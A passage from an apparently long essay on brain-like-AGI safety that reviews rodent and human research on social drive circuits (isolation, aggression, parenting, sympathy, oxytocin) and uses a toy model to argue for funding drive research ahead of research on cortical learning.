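Any proposed drive must also address the symbol grounding problem. "Evolution gave people a drive to do X in situation Y" isn't a usable rule until someone explains how the steering subsystem detects Y. Byrnes rejects the idea, defended by Robert Trivers and others, that people have a specific instinct for self-deception, because he thinks no innate circuit could detect the right thoughts. He instead explains flattering self-images through Approval Reward, since thinking about yourself tends to involve imagining how you look to others.

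Byrnes doesn't expect theory alone to be enough. To find the person signal, he suggests locating an innate face detector, tracing which cells it connects to and testing them one by one. The steering subsystem contains hundreds of small groups of cells, so even a rough rule could save experimenters years of work by narrowing down where to look first.

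## Mapping social drive circuits in rodents

Finding the cells behind a social drive in mice usually takes five steps. The experimenter identifies a type of neuron by the genes it expresses, records from these neurons while the animal behaves, switches them on and off, traces their connections, and tests whether the animal will work to activate them or to avoid their activation. Only the last step bears directly on what the brain rewards (question B), because a circuit can make a mouse bite without making biting pleasant.

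The need for company is a good example because one team took it through all five steps. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult sister mice who lived together and kept each alone for up to five days. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more she interacted with her sister in the first ten minutes after reuniting. An hour together was enough to satisfy a mouse that had spent five days alone. All six strains tested showed this rebound, some much more strongly than others. The rebound resembles eating after a fast, so the team looked in the hypothalamus for a circuit like those that control hunger.

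### The isolation circuit in five steps

Neurons that have just been active switch on a gene called c-fos. Liu and colleagues checked brain tissue for c-fos and found two separate groups of cells in the medial preoptic nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus involved in social behaviour. One group was active when a mouse was alone, and the other when she rejoined her sister.

They worked out which cell types these were with help from an existing atlas, published in *Molecular, spatial, and functional single-cell profiling of the hypothalamic preoptic region* (2018). Moffitt, Bambah-Mukku and colleagues built the atlas by measuring gene activity in about 31,000 separated cells, then imaging 155 genes in more than 900,000 cells without taking the tissue apart, which preserved each cell's position. The atlas distinguishes about 70 populations of neurons in a region that makes up roughly a fifth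 of the hypothalamus. The isolation neurons matched one excitatory population, and most of the reunion neurons matched an inhibitory one. Moffitt and colleagues warn that weakly activated populations may not produce enough c-fos to detect, so this step can miss cells.

For the second step, the team implanted tiny lenses and watched the cells light up as they became active. The isolation neurons quickly fell silent when a sister arrived and started again when she left. The more active they had been, the stronger the rebound. Food, a pup, an unfamiliar female and being held up by the tail did not produce the same pattern, so the cells weren't simply responding to stress or excitement. But recordings can't show that cells cause a behaviour, because neurons that merely registered being alone would look much the same.

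The third step uses optogenetics, in which experimenters give chosen neurons a gene that lets light switch them on or off. When Liu and colleagues activated the isolation neurons in mice that already had company, the mice sought more contact. Activating them before a reunion also increased contact afterwards, and longer activation had a larger effect. Silencing them reduced the rebound. Activating the reunion neurons in isolated mice also reduced the rebound, as if the mice had already had enough company. Silencing the reunion neurons did not make the rebound larger, which may be because the method missed some of the cells or because something else also satisfies the need. Light can also make neurons fire in patterns they never produce naturally, so these experiments are better evidence of what the cells can do than of what they normally do.

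The team traced connections using viruses that spread along them. Reunion neurons connect directly to isolation neurons and can inhibit them. Isolation neurons send fibres to many places, and the team stimulated two of these branches separately. Stimulating the branch to the habenula, an area involved in unpleasant emotions, made mice avoid the place where it happened but did not affect eating or social behaviour. Stimulating the branch to an area that controls hunger made mice eat less without making them avoid anything. A wiring diagram alone could not have shown that the two branches have different effects.

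Finally, the team let mice move freely between chambers and turned on the light only in one. The mice avoided that chamber when the light activated their isolation neurons and preferred it when the light activated their reunion neurons. Mice therefore seem to find being alone punishing and company rewarding. The test doesn't show how strong either signal is, but experimenters could measure this roughly by making a mouse press a lever for the light and counting how many times she is willing to press. James Olds and Peter Milner used a similar test in 1954 and found that rats would press a lever to stimulate parts of their own brains.

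### How a mouse knows it has company

The team tested one sense after another to find the input to the reward function. Blind mice had a normal rebound. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider had about as large a rebound after three days as mice that lived entirely alone. A drug that dulled touch made reunited mice take longer to be satisfied. Mice without certain touch-sensitive neurons had a smaller rebound, presumably because they felt less difference between company and isolation.

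The team then gave mice two tunnels, one lined with soft cloth. In the strain with the strongest rebound, isolated mice preferred the cloth tunnel. Running through it 30 times reduced their rebound, while running through the bare tunnel didn't. The cloth inhibited more than 90 percent of the 15 recorded isolation neurons and excited about 35 percent of the 27 reunion neurons.

A mouse can partly satisfy her need for company with a piece of cloth. This fits Byrnes's view that innate circuits rely on crude detectors, because gentle touch is much easier to detect than the presence of a sister. A machine with a copy of this drive might also find ways to satisfy it without people. But the result may not hold for all mice, since another strain had no preference for cloth.

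### The drive as a formula

These findings suggest a reward function with a set point, like the temperature on a thermostat. Let C be a store of recent contact, with a set point of 1, and let the mouse's need be

D = 1 − C

If the store empties over five days alone and refills in an hour of contact, C falls by 1/120 per hour in isolation and rises by 1 per hour in company. This is a simplification, because the real need doesn't grow at a constant rate. The reward could then be

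reward per hour = −p × D + q × (fall in D per hour)

The first term makes loneliness unpleasant, which corresponds to the isolation neurons. The second makes relief pleasant, which corresponds roughly to the reunion neurons. Suppose p is 2 and q is 10. After 60 hours alone, D is 0.5 and the first term subtracts 1 per hour from the mouse's reward. When she rejoins her sister, D falls to zero within half an hour and the second term adds a total of 5. Further contact adds nothing until she has been alone again.

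The second term is negative while the need is growing. If the brain rewarded relief but never punished loneliness, a mouse could collect a reward of 10 × 0.1 = 1 each time she left her sisters for 12 hours and came back. The chamber tests can't rule out every version of the formula, but an experimenter could learn more by letting a mouse control the door between herself and her sisters.

Several parts of the reward function are still missing:

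- Touch is only part of the detector. The neurons responded differently to a returning sister and an unfamiliar female, so they may also receive information about who the other mouse is. It's also possible that mice touch strangers differently.
- Nobody has found where the brain keeps track of time spent alone. More isolation neurons become active as isolation continues, but Liu and colleagues also suggest slow-acting chemical messengers and changes in synapses.
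- The values of p and q are unknown and probably differ between strains. To predict what a mouse will do, a researcher would also have to know how she weighs company against food and safety.
- The team tested only females, because isolated males tend to fight or mate when they meet another mouse.
- It isn't clear how the signal trains the rest of the brain. Reunion releases dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, so the signal probably reaches the learning subsystem.

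### Circuits for actions and circuits for rewards

Aggression shows why it's important to distinguish an action from a reward. In *Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus*, Lin, Boyle and colleagues (2011) used light to activate neurons in one part of the ventromedial hypothalamus of male mice. The mice then attacked other males, females and even inanimate objects. According to *Ventromedial Nucleus of the Hypothalamus Neurons Under the Magnifying Glass*, these neurons fire faster as a male gets closer to attacking another male and more slowly as he gets closer to mating with a female. Silencing them reduces attacks.

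In 2014 Hyosang Lee, David Anderson and colleagues narrowed this down to neurons with a particular oestrogen receptor. Caltech reported that strongly activating these neurons made a male attack another male or even a female. *Female mouse tears contain an anti-aggression pheromone* reports that as the activating light got stronger, the mice first only mounted, then both mounted and attacked, and finally only attacked. The same cells can therefore contribute to two quite different behaviours, depending on how active they are.

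In 2016, Annegret Falkner, Dayu Lin and colleagues found that some male mice would learn a task to gain access to a weaker male they could attack. These males evidently found fighting rewarding, whereas a mouse that attacks an inanimate object when a light comes on might not enjoy attacking. Neurons in the same area became active while the males were seeking a fight, and silencing the area made them seek fights less. In *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression*, Hashikawa, Hashikawa and colleagues (2017) therefore treat the area as driving both attack and the search for opportunities to attack. The cells might, however, produce the desire to fight without being the source of the reward.

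Research on parenting has separated the two more clearly. Virgin male mice usually attack pups, but they start caring for pups around the time their own are due. Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014), in *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, found that many of the preoptic neurons active during parenting produce galanin, a chemical messenger. They killed about 60 percent of these neurons in some mice. Among males that had lost more than half, 2 of 14 cared for pups three weeks after mating, compared with 9 of 12 control males. When the team used light to activate the neurons in virgin males, the males groomed the pups and attacked them in 2 of 18 trials, compared with 18 of 19 without the light.

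Activating the whole population therefore changed the males' behaviour without showing what they wanted. Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018), in *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, stimulated separate branches of the galanin neurons. Stimulating the branch to the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain area that helps control movement, increased grooming but did not make mice climb a barrier more often to reach pups. Stimulating the branch to the ventral tegmental area, which contains many dopamine neurons, made mice cross the barrier more often without increasing grooming. Silencing each branch reduced the behaviour that stimulating it had increased.

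Virgin males still attacked pups after the second branch drove them over the barrier. A builder who copied only this signal would get a machine that sought out infants but might not treat them kindly. Even this branch only partly answers question B, because crossing a barrier shows motivation but not which part of the encounter is rewarding. The branch's activity also didn't change significantly during normal parenting, although it responded weakly in 4 of 12 mice as they entered the nest.

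### Helping and comforting

The drive behind sympathy matters more to the worry and is harder to separate from other drives. In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason put a rat in an arena with a cagemate trapped in a tube. Over several days, 23 of 30 rats learned to open the tube, compared with 5 of 40 in control conditions. Alan Silberberg and colleagues argued in 2014 that the rats may have wanted company. If so, their behavior reflected something closer to the isolation drive than to sympathy.

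Mice also comfort each other. In 2021 Ye Emily Wu, Weizhe Hong and colleagues found that mice groom a stressed companion more than a calm one. A group of neurons in the medial amygdala promotes this grooming through a connection to the medial preoptic area. In 2025 Wenjian Sun, Li Zhang and colleagues reported that mice lick an anaesthetised companion's mouth and pull its tongue, which helps it wake up sooner. They also reported that oxytocin neurons in the hypothalamus contribute to this behaviour. These studies identify cells that help produce helpful actions, but a mouse could groom or lick a companion without finding the companion's recovery rewarding.

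Julen Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues tested the reward more directly in 2020. They let rats choose between two levers that delivered food, then made each rat's preferred lever also shock a neighbouring rat. Many rats switched to the other lever. Byrnes's Sympathy Reward should produce this kind of behaviour, though the rats might have disliked the neighbour's squeals for some other reason. The effect disappeared when the experimenters suppressed activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, which is part of the learning subsystem.

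### Whether motives are in the hypothalamus

That last result supports the objection that motives may be spread across the cortex, amygdala and striatum, in which case mapping cells in the hypothalamus would never produce a list of drives. Kohl and colleagues found that the galanin neurons receive direct input from more than 20 areas. Moffitt and colleagues found that only a few preoptic populations responded strongly during each social behaviour, but many others responded weakly.

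A 1968 experiment is weaker evidence against fixed drives than it seems. Elliot Valenstein and colleagues passed current through electrodes in the hypothalamus of rats, which made some of them eat. When the experimenters took the food away and continued the stimulation, many of the rats began to drink or gnaw wood instead, so the same electrode could apparently produce different motives. However, *Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression* explains that current also activates fibres that only pass through the area. The electrodes probably activated cells with several different functions.

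Byrnes can also reply that his theory requires the cortex, since a rat has to learn that a lever hurts its neighbour. Both accounts therefore predict that suppressing the right part of the cortex will stop the rat from avoiding the lever. They differ over whether a basic form of the motive would exist without the cortex.

In 1981 Michael Murphy, Paul MacLean and Sherri Hamilton reported that hamsters without a neocortex from birth still played and cared for their young. But when the damage included the cingulate cortex and some of the hippocampus beneath it, the hamsters stopped playing and were worse mothers. The results favour innate circuits below the neocortex, but they also suggest that older parts of the cortex do more than Byrnes's division implies. The evidence for a drive in the hypothalamus is fairly strong for isolation and aggression, but for sympathy the idea is still mostly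 a hypothesis.

### Why the work is slow

Some of the relevant cells are very rare. The neurons that release the hormone controlling reproduction were too scarce among Moffitt and colleagues' 31,000 separated cells to form their own group. They formed one only when the team imaged many more cells.

Functions also overlap. One preoptic population in the atlas was active in females during mating, in males during fights, in virgin males attacking pups and in fathers caring for them. An experimenter who studied only one of these situations would probably misidentify the cells' function. Galanin marked ten populations, only one of which was active during parenting in both sexes. This may help explain why killing galanin neurons also impaired mating, and why activating them reduced fighting between males.

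Mapping these circuits takes many more experiments because their activity can vary with sex and hormones. Kohl and colleagues found that different inputs to the galanin neurons were active in mothers, fathers and virgin females. *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* (2026) suggests that males may have one pathway that promotes killing infants and another that suppresses it and promotes care. Chen and Macosko note that the strength of innate drives also changes with puberty, body fat and dominance. A reward function measured in one group of mice may therefore have the wrong settings for another.

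Breeding takes time too. Liu and colleagues crossed one of their genetically modified lines with their chosen strain for more than nine generations. At about ten weeks per generation, this takes nearly two years, and faster computers can't shorten it. Eighteen people worked on the project, which appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in a journal in February 2025.

Based on the dates on published papers, a rough estimate of five years per drive circuit seems reasonable, though it leaves out the work before the first paper. Wu and colleagues submitted their paper on galanin neurons in May 2013, and Kohl and colleagues published theirs, which separated grooming from the motivation to reach pups, in April 2018. For aggression, about five years passed between the first optogenetic experiments and the study of mice seeking fights.

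If the whole hypothalamus is as varied as the preoptic region, it has about 350 populations of neurons. If one in five of those matters for social drives and each needs its own five-year project, the 70 projects would take a single team 350 years. Ten teams starting now and working in parallel would finish in about 2061, and fifty teams in about 2033. Byrnes's timeline implied that cortical learning would be reverse-engineered between about 2029 and 2049.

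The one-in-five share is a guess. The teams can build on existing results, and newer atlases make the first step easier. *A spatial and projection-based transcriptomic atlas of paraventricular hypothalamic cell types* (2025) mapped 503 genes across another part of the hypothalamus using only six mice. But the estimate leaves out some important populations in the brainstem, and a finished project may not produce a usable rule. The isolation circuit has been through all five steps, and its reward function is still a sketch with invented weights.

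## Carrying rodent findings over to humans

Mapping a drive in mice answers question B only for mice. To find out whether people have the same drive, researchers need to make four comparisons:

1. Do people have neurons with much the same active genes as the mouse neurons?
2. Do those neurons have similar connections?
3. Does activating them produce a similar behaviour or feeling?
4. Do the same things satisfy the drive in both species? A circuit might make both mice and people seek company, for example, but respond to touch in mice and to conversation in people.

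Hunger research shows that a drive can pass all four. *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* (Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues, 2025) describes a pathway that senses body fat through the hormone leptin. Mutations that disrupt this pathway cause severe obesity in both mice and people, and doctors now treat some rare genetic forms of obesity with a drug that acts on one of its receptors. For social drives, there is a fair amount of evidence about cell types but much less about everything else.

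### Matching cell types

In 2023 Kimberly Siletti and colleagues published the first census of cells across the whole adult human brain. They measured gene activity in more than three million cell nuclei from 106 locations. The Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy* lists 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters, with high diversity in the midbrain and hindbrain, as in mice. Scientific American reports that nearly all the tissue came from three men. The census therefore can't show how women's cells differ, although sex affects several social circuits in mice.

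The 2025 map covers the hypothalamus in more detail, using 433,369 nuclei from 11 donors, three of them from an earlier whole-brain dataset. Tadross and colleagues compared its neurons with those in a mouse atlas, *HypoMap*:

| | Human neuron clusters | Mouse neuron clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 413 | 320 |
| With a match in the other species | 282 (68%) | 250 (78%) |
| Without a match | 131 (32%) | 70 (22%) |

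Some matches are missing because the two atlases cover slightly different areas. But in a group of neurons that both atlases sampled well, 30 of 91 human clusters (33 percent) still had no mouse counterpart, so sampling differences are probably not the main explanation.

A match can also be imprecise. Five mouse subtypes of one type of hunger neuron all matched a single human cluster, perhaps because the mouse atlas had 5,244 of these cells and the human one had 373. Matched neurons may also respond to different signals. One human group has receptors for both leptin and the hormone that the obesity drug semaglutide imitates, whereas in mice these receptors mark two separate populations. Some human neurons that make the hormone vasopressin also have an active oxytocin gene, along with other genes that mark different cells in mice. These may be exceptions, since *A spatial and projection-based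 transcriptomic atlas of paraventricular hypothalamic cell types* found that hormone-producing neurons in that part of the hypothalamus are very similar in the two species.

The totals don't show whether the neurons behind isolation, parenting and aggression are among the 250 mouse clusters with a human match. The human ventromedial hypothalamus does contain cells that express the same oestrogen receptor gene as the mouse's aggression neurons. That is weak evidence of a match, because one gene can mark many cell populations, as galanin does in the mouse preoptic region.

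Two newer atlases compare primate species, but in other parts of the brain. *Transcriptomic diversity of amygdalar subdivisions across humans and nonhuman primates* (Totty, Cervera Juanes and colleagues, 2025) covers the amygdala, and *Cross-species consensus atlas of the primate basal ganglia* (Johansen, Fu and colleagues, 2025) covers the basal ganglia, which include the striatum. Even the learning subsystem has changed somewhat since rodents and primates diverged. *Evolutionary convergence and divergence of hippocampal cytoarchitecture between rodents and primates* reports primate-specific excitatory neurons near the hippocampus.

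If a mouse circuit has a 78 percent chance of having matching cells in people and an 80 percent chance of passing each of the other three comparisons, about 40 percent of mouse circuits (0.78 × 0.8³) would carry over to people. The 80 percent is invented to show how losses could add up. If mice have 70 social circuits in the hypothalamus, as in the earlier rough estimate, about 28 would carry over. Researchers wouldn't know in advance which 28, and they would miss any circuit that only people have.

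### Connections and imaging

Experimenters trace connections in mice by injecting viruses into the brain, which they can't do in healthy people. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can estimate the routes of large bundles of fibres, but it can't identify which type of cell a fibre comes from.

Patients who already have electrodes in their brains provide more direct evidence. *Complex negative emotions induced by electrical stimulation of the human hypothalamus* (Parvizi, Veit and colleagues, 2022) describes one patient with electrodes in 170 brain regions. Single pulses to the hypothalamus produced responses in the amygdala, the hippocampus, the insula and several parts of the frontal cortex. Signals from the hypothalamus evidently reach areas involved in emotion and decisions, but this method can't identify the cells that carry them.

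Functional imaging has the same problem. An ordinary scanner averages activity over cubes about 3 millimetres wide. A high-field scanner can reduce the width to about 1 millimetre, but each cube still contains thousands of neurons. In mice, the neurons active during isolation and those active at reunion lie in the same small nucleus. If people have the same arrangement, a rise in one group's activity could hide a fall in the other's.

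High-field studies of deep structures also tend to be small. In 2013 Ajay Satpute and colleagues scanned 11 people while they looked at unpleasant pictures, and distinguished activity in different parts of the periaqueductal grey. *A high-resolution in vivo magnetic resonance imaging atlas of the human hypothalamic region* is based on scans of 990 healthy young adults, but it maps anatomy, not activity.

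The most relevant imaging result for the isolation drive comes from a 2020 study in which Livia Tomova, Rebecca Saxe and colleagues had 40 adults spend ten hours alone and, on another day, ten hours without food. Scans in an ordinary scanner showed that, after isolation, a midbrain area rich in dopamine neurons responded more strongly to pictures of people socialising, much as it responded to pictures of food after fasting. So people probably have a need for company that grows with time alone. It is unknown whether this need depends on the same preoptic neurons as in mice.

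### Stimulation in patients

Chen and Macosko cite case studies in which people felt despair or shame when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus. If stimulating these regions can produce social emotions, the regions probably help generate those emotions. They also cite cases of extreme generosity, but stimulation didn't cause those, and each kind of case is rare.

The despair occurred in a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and no history of depression. In *Transient Acute Depression Induced by High-Frequency Deep-Brain Stimulation*, Bejjani, Damier and colleagues (1999) describe testing the lowest contact on one of her electrodes, in the substantia nigra, part of the midbrain. Within five seconds she looked profoundly sad. She began to cry, spoke of guilt and worthlessness, and said she no longer wanted to live. She recovered less than 90 seconds after the current stopped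 and was soon joking and pulling the examiner's tie.

The doctors repeated the test on two later days and got the same result, and pretending to switch the current on or off had no effect, so the current almost certainly caused the despair. However, current through contacts 2 millimetres higher didn't change her mood, and none of the other 19 patients at the centre reacted this way. Bejjani and colleagues could not tell whether the current had affected cells in the substantia nigra or fibres passing through it.

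Parvizi and colleagues stimulated a patient's brain close to the ventromedial hypothalamus, where stimulation makes male mice attack. The patient felt profound shame, sadness and fear, but no anger, and the team confirmed the effect with sham stimulation. People may have a shame circuit there. Alternatively, since mice also have neurons in the same nucleus that make them freeze or flee, the current may have activated an old defensive circuit, and the patient's cortex may have interpreted the resulting state as shame. We can't tell which explanation is right from one patient's description.

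*Reckless Generosity, Parkinson's Disease and Dopamine* (Amstutz, Michelis and colleagues, 2021) describes three men who became overly generous as a side effect of drugs that imitate dopamine, and mentions three similar patients whom another team had described. One man gave his massage therapist an estimated 2.9 million Swiss francs over four years. Another, a taxi driver, gave customers free rides and lent some of them thousands of francs. The men said they felt compassion or couldn't refuse. Two became less generous after their doctors reduced or replaced the drug, while the third continued for another five months.

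These drugs affect more than compassion. The same men had elevated moods and stronger sex drives, and the taxi driver also lost a lot of money on the stock market. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* describes a patient who maimed and killed dozens of cats after starting ropinirole, a drug that two of the generous men had taken. The cases suggest that dopamine drugs can weaken restraint or change what people find rewarding, but don't identify a circuit for generosity.

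Larger groups of patients give a better idea of what usually happens. Neudorfer, Elias and colleagues (2021), in *Mapping autonomic, mood and cognitive effects of hypothalamic region deep brain stimulation*, catalogued 627 immediate responses to stimulation in 58 people with mild Alzheimer's disease. A racing heart made up 31 percent of the responses and warmth 25 percent. Together with flushing and high blood pressure, they accounted for about 72 percent. Some patients felt fear.

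The electrodes in these patients were near the fornix, a bundle of fibres involved in memory, which may also explain the déjà vu on Chen and Macosko's list. *Deep Brain Stimulation as a Tool for Improving Cognitive Functioning in Alzheimer's Dementia* recounts that case, in which a man receiving stimulation for obesity suddenly saw himself in a situation from 20 years earlier. His experience is probably better evidence about memory than about drives.

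Even so, these patients can report what they feel, which rodents cannot do. Jules Masserman stimulated the hypothalamus in cats and, according to *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*, concluded that their emotional displays were mechanical, partly because the cats could go on drinking milk or licking their fur. Bejjani's patient said she felt despair, so stimulation can produce more than an outward display, at least in people.

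### Damage and inherited disorders

Tumours have the opposite drawback to electrodes, because they last for years and damage many kinds of cell. In 1969 Alexander Reeves and Fred Plum described a young woman whose tumour had destroyed her ventromedial hypothalamus. She overate and attacked people. In mice, silencing certain neurons in this area reduces attacks. Her case does not necessarily contradict this finding, because the tumour would also have destroyed any neighbouring cells that restrained aggression.

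Some children are born with a hamartoma, a benign lump of misplaced tissue, in the hypothalamus. In 2001 Weissenberger and colleagues studied 12 such children and diagnosed oppositional defiant disorder, a pattern of angry and uncooperative behaviour, in 10 of them. The children also had epilepsy, which could itself have affected their behaviour.

Prader-Willi syndrome results from the loss of several genes that are normally active only on the father's copy of chromosome 15. People with it are almost constantly hungry and often have temper outbursts and trouble getting along with others. In 1995 Dick Swaab and colleagues examined the brains of five people with the syndrome and counted 42 percent fewer oxytocin neurons than normal in one part of the hypothalamus. If this shortage caused the social problems, extra oxytocin might relieve them. In 2011 Maithé Tauber and colleagues gave 24 adults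 a single dose of oxytocin or a placebo and found more trust and less disruptive behavior after oxytocin. In 2014 Stewart Einfeld and colleagues tested repeated doses in 30 people and found little benefit.

### Oxytocin in voles and people

Much of the interest in oxytocin came from studies of prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs. Researchers test for a bond by letting a vole choose between its partner and a stranger, and measuring how long it huddles with each. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* describes experiments in which oxytocin infused into a female's brain made her prefer a male partner, and a drug that blocks oxytocin's receptor prevented the preference. *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals* explains that prairie voles also have more of these receptors in reward areas than montane voles, which don't form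 lasting pairs.

The findings in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* (2023) were therefore surprising. Berendzen and colleagues disabled the receptor's gene in three separate lines of voles, and both sexes still preferred their partners and looked after their pups. The mothers also produced milk, though less than usual, according to UCSF's *Fresh Questions About Oxytocin as the ‘Love Hormone’ Behind Pair Bonding* (2023).

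The older experiments weren't necessarily wrong. A drug removes the receptor's effect suddenly in an adult, whereas these voles had never had a working receptor. *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment* notes that the receptor's gene is already active in rat and mouse embryos and may help build social circuits, so the voles' brains could have developed differently to compensate. The blocking drugs might also have affected other receptors.

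The receptor does affect bonding. *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* reports that females without it were less friendly when they first investigated an unfamiliar male, and that their nucleus accumbens was less active, but they still became affectionate towards partners. Males without the receptor showed more friendly interest in new females. Oxytocin seems to influence how bonding begins, but something else can produce the bond. Anyone who had copied only the oxytocin system into a machine as "the pair-bonding drive" would have missed whatever else can produce it.

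Early results in people were also more impressive than later ones. In 2005, Michael Kosfeld and colleagues had volunteers decide how much money to entrust to a stranger. After a nasal spray of oxytocin, 13 of 29 handed over the maximum, compared with 6 of 29 after a placebo. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the experiment with 677 people in 2020 and found no overall effect on trust.

Trials in autism followed a similar course. In a 2016 trial of 31 young children by Yatawara and colleagues, parents reported better social responsiveness after five weeks of oxytocin. In 2021 Linmarie Sikich and colleagues reported no benefit from 24 weeks of treatment in a trial of 290 children and teenagers.

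These failures are a good reason to test a proposed human drive in hundreds of people before putting it into a machine. They don't show that people lack the voles' circuits, because it's unclear how much oxytocin from a nasal spray reaches the brain, and any that does can act in many places at once.

### Motives that rodents may lack

Guilt seems to require the thought that you have harmed someone, and pride seems to require the thought that others would admire you. Rodents may have simpler versions of both. For example, some rats stop pressing a preferred lever when it starts to shock a neighbour. To show something closer to guilt, a rat would have to make amends afterwards, perhaps by working harder to feed a neighbour it had shocked than to feed one shocked by a machine. Even then, it might only be responding to the neighbour's lingering distress.

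Monkeys and apes are a more promising source of evidence, but the results on fairness have been disappointing. In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal tested five female capuchin monkeys and found that they often refused a piece of cucumber after seeing another monkey get a grape for the same task. In 2024 Oded Ritov and colleagues pooled data from 23 studies of 18 species and found no good evidence that animals reject unequal rewards because of the inequality. The capuchins may instead have been disappointed with an experimenter who had grapes but offered cucumber. If a sense of fairness is innate in people, it may have evolved too recently to study in any other species.

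Primates are more useful for studying motives such as aggression and concern for others. In 1969 Bryan Robinson and colleagues used remote-controlled electrodes in a subordinate rhesus monkey's hypothalamus to make it attack the dominant male, and the two eventually swapped ranks. In 2013 Steve Chang and colleagues recorded from monkeys that could give juice to themselves, to another monkey or to nobody. When the other monkey got the juice, some neurons fired in the anterior cingulate cortex, the region that rats need to avoid harming a neighbour.

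Monkeys also recognise one another by sight, so researchers can use them to study how a social circuit works when smell matters less. But monkeys are expensive, breed slowly, and can't tell experimenters whether they feel ashamed. *Brain Spatial Genomics Atlases* notes that ethical limits make samples hard to obtain and that incomplete macaque atlases leave many cells without reliable labels.

### Old circuits or new ones

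Mice learn about each other largely through smell. Lisa Stowers, Catherine Dulac and colleagues showed in 2002 that male mice without *Trpc2*, a gene that a pheromone-detecting organ in the nose depends on, tried to mate with intruding males instead of fighting them. In humans, this gene no longer works and the organ appears to have no function. If people share the mouse's aggression circuit, it must get its information some other way.

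Evolution may have kept the circuits and changed their inputs. The 250 matched cell clusters fit this idea, as do the similar effects of leptin mutations in mice and people. Some inputs may not have needed to change. Human skin has nerve fibres that respond to gentle stroking, and touch is part of what satisfies an isolated mouse. Byrnes's theory explains how other inputs could change easily. If a predictor learns from the cortex which situations call for a reaction, the same circuit can respond to a scent in a mouse and to an insulting email in a person. Researchers could then get much of the human reward function from rodents, and would mainly need human data to find the innate detectors that train the predictors, such as those for faces and voices.

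The alternative is that people have new circuits that only human data can reveal. A third of the human clusters in the well-sampled group have no mouse counterpart, and stimulation near the ventromedial hypothalamus caused shame instead of rage. Neither finding is strong evidence for new social drives. Many of the unmatched cells may regulate appetite or hormones, and the defensive explanation already mentioned could account for the shame. Old circuits with new inputs therefore seem the better guess for isolation, aggression and parental care. There is too little evidence on guilt and fairness to favour either view.

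Researchers could test the first view directly by looking in the macaque hypothalamus for the counterpart of the mouse's isolation neurons, then recording from those cells while a monkey was alone. If the neurons stopped firing when the monkey saw a familiar companion through glass, the old circuit would have acquired a visual input. If they responded only to touch, or not to company at all, monkeys' liking for seeing each other would have to come from some other circuit.

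To study shame and guilt, hospitals could pool data from patients who need electrodes near the hypothalamus anyway. Each hospital would ask the same questions about loneliness, shame, guilt and affection during real and sham stimulation, and record exactly where the current went. If one patient in 20 has such a reaction, as in Bejjani's group, a study needs 59 patients for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, and about 200 to expect ten. Researchers could then examine donated brain tissue from the sites that produced each emotion. If stimulation repeatedly produced shame at sites where most neurons have mouse counterparts, experimenters could look for its precursor in mice. Rodent studies probably could not explain shame if those sites were full of human-specific cells.

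## Choosing which brain research to fund

Recording from isolated monkeys or pooling data from hospital patients would cost money that a funder could spend on other neuroscience or on AI safety research unrelated to brains. The main argument for funding such projects first is differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies so that they arrive before dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

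Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, give the example of low-emission technologies, which governments have promoted to limit climate change. They say the approach is useful only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival, and they find that both are sometimes possible. They treat the approach as one consideration among several, not as a substitute for other kinds of governance.

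The principle favours funding research on what the brain rewards (question B) ahead of research on how it learns (question A). Byrnes follows the same reasoning when he gives five stars to research on social instincts and minus five to research on the brain's learning algorithms. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 15. Conclusion*, he gives only three stars to checking whether his own account of the brain is right. He takes off one star because he is already confident in the account, although he calls that confidence unjustifiable, and another because the checking could come uncomfortably close to working out how the cortex learns. A funder who doesn't share his confidence should rate this work higher, since a review by a few independent neuroscientists would cost very little compared with a programme that relies on his theory.

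### A toy model of the race

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much the choice could matter. Suppose researchers take an average of 15 years to solve cortical learning (a rate of λ = 1/15 a year) and an average of 40 years to solve social drives (μ = 1/40). Both waiting times follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of a solution next year stays the same however long people have been trying. Once somebody has the learning algorithm, building a capable system takes another two years.

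The capable system comes before knowledge of the drives if researchers solve learning first, which has a probability of λ/(λ + μ), and the drives then remain unsolved during the two years of building, which has a probability of e^(−2μ). Multiplying these gives

P = λ/(λ + μ) × e^(−2μ)

| | Learning solved first | Drives still unsolved two years later | Capability first (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rates | 0.727 | 0.951 | 0.69 |
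| Drive research twice as fast (μ = 1/20) | 0.571 | 0.905 | 0.52 |
| Learning research slower (λ = 1/20) | 0.667 | 0.951 | 0.63 |

Halving the rate of learning research would lower P to 0.54, almost as far as doubling drive research would. Slowing learning research seems much less effective when a small slowdown is compared with that doubling. Halving the rate would also delay the capable system by 15 years on average, which would help every other kind of safety work. The practical advantage of funding drive research is that a funder can do it without anyone else's cooperation.

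More money may not speed up research so easily, because mice take just as long to mature however well funded the laboratory is. If doubling the budget made drive research only 40 percent faster, P would be 0.61.

The exponential distribution is also a strong assumption, since it allows researchers to solve the drives tomorrow by luck. Mapping many circuits is more like a series of steps. If the drives take five steps averaging eight years each, the average wait is still 40 years, but P rises to 0.87. Doubling the speed of every step lowers P to 0.65, while slowing learning research to 1/20 instead lowers it to 0.79. The starting position looks worse in this version, and money for drive research does more to improve it.

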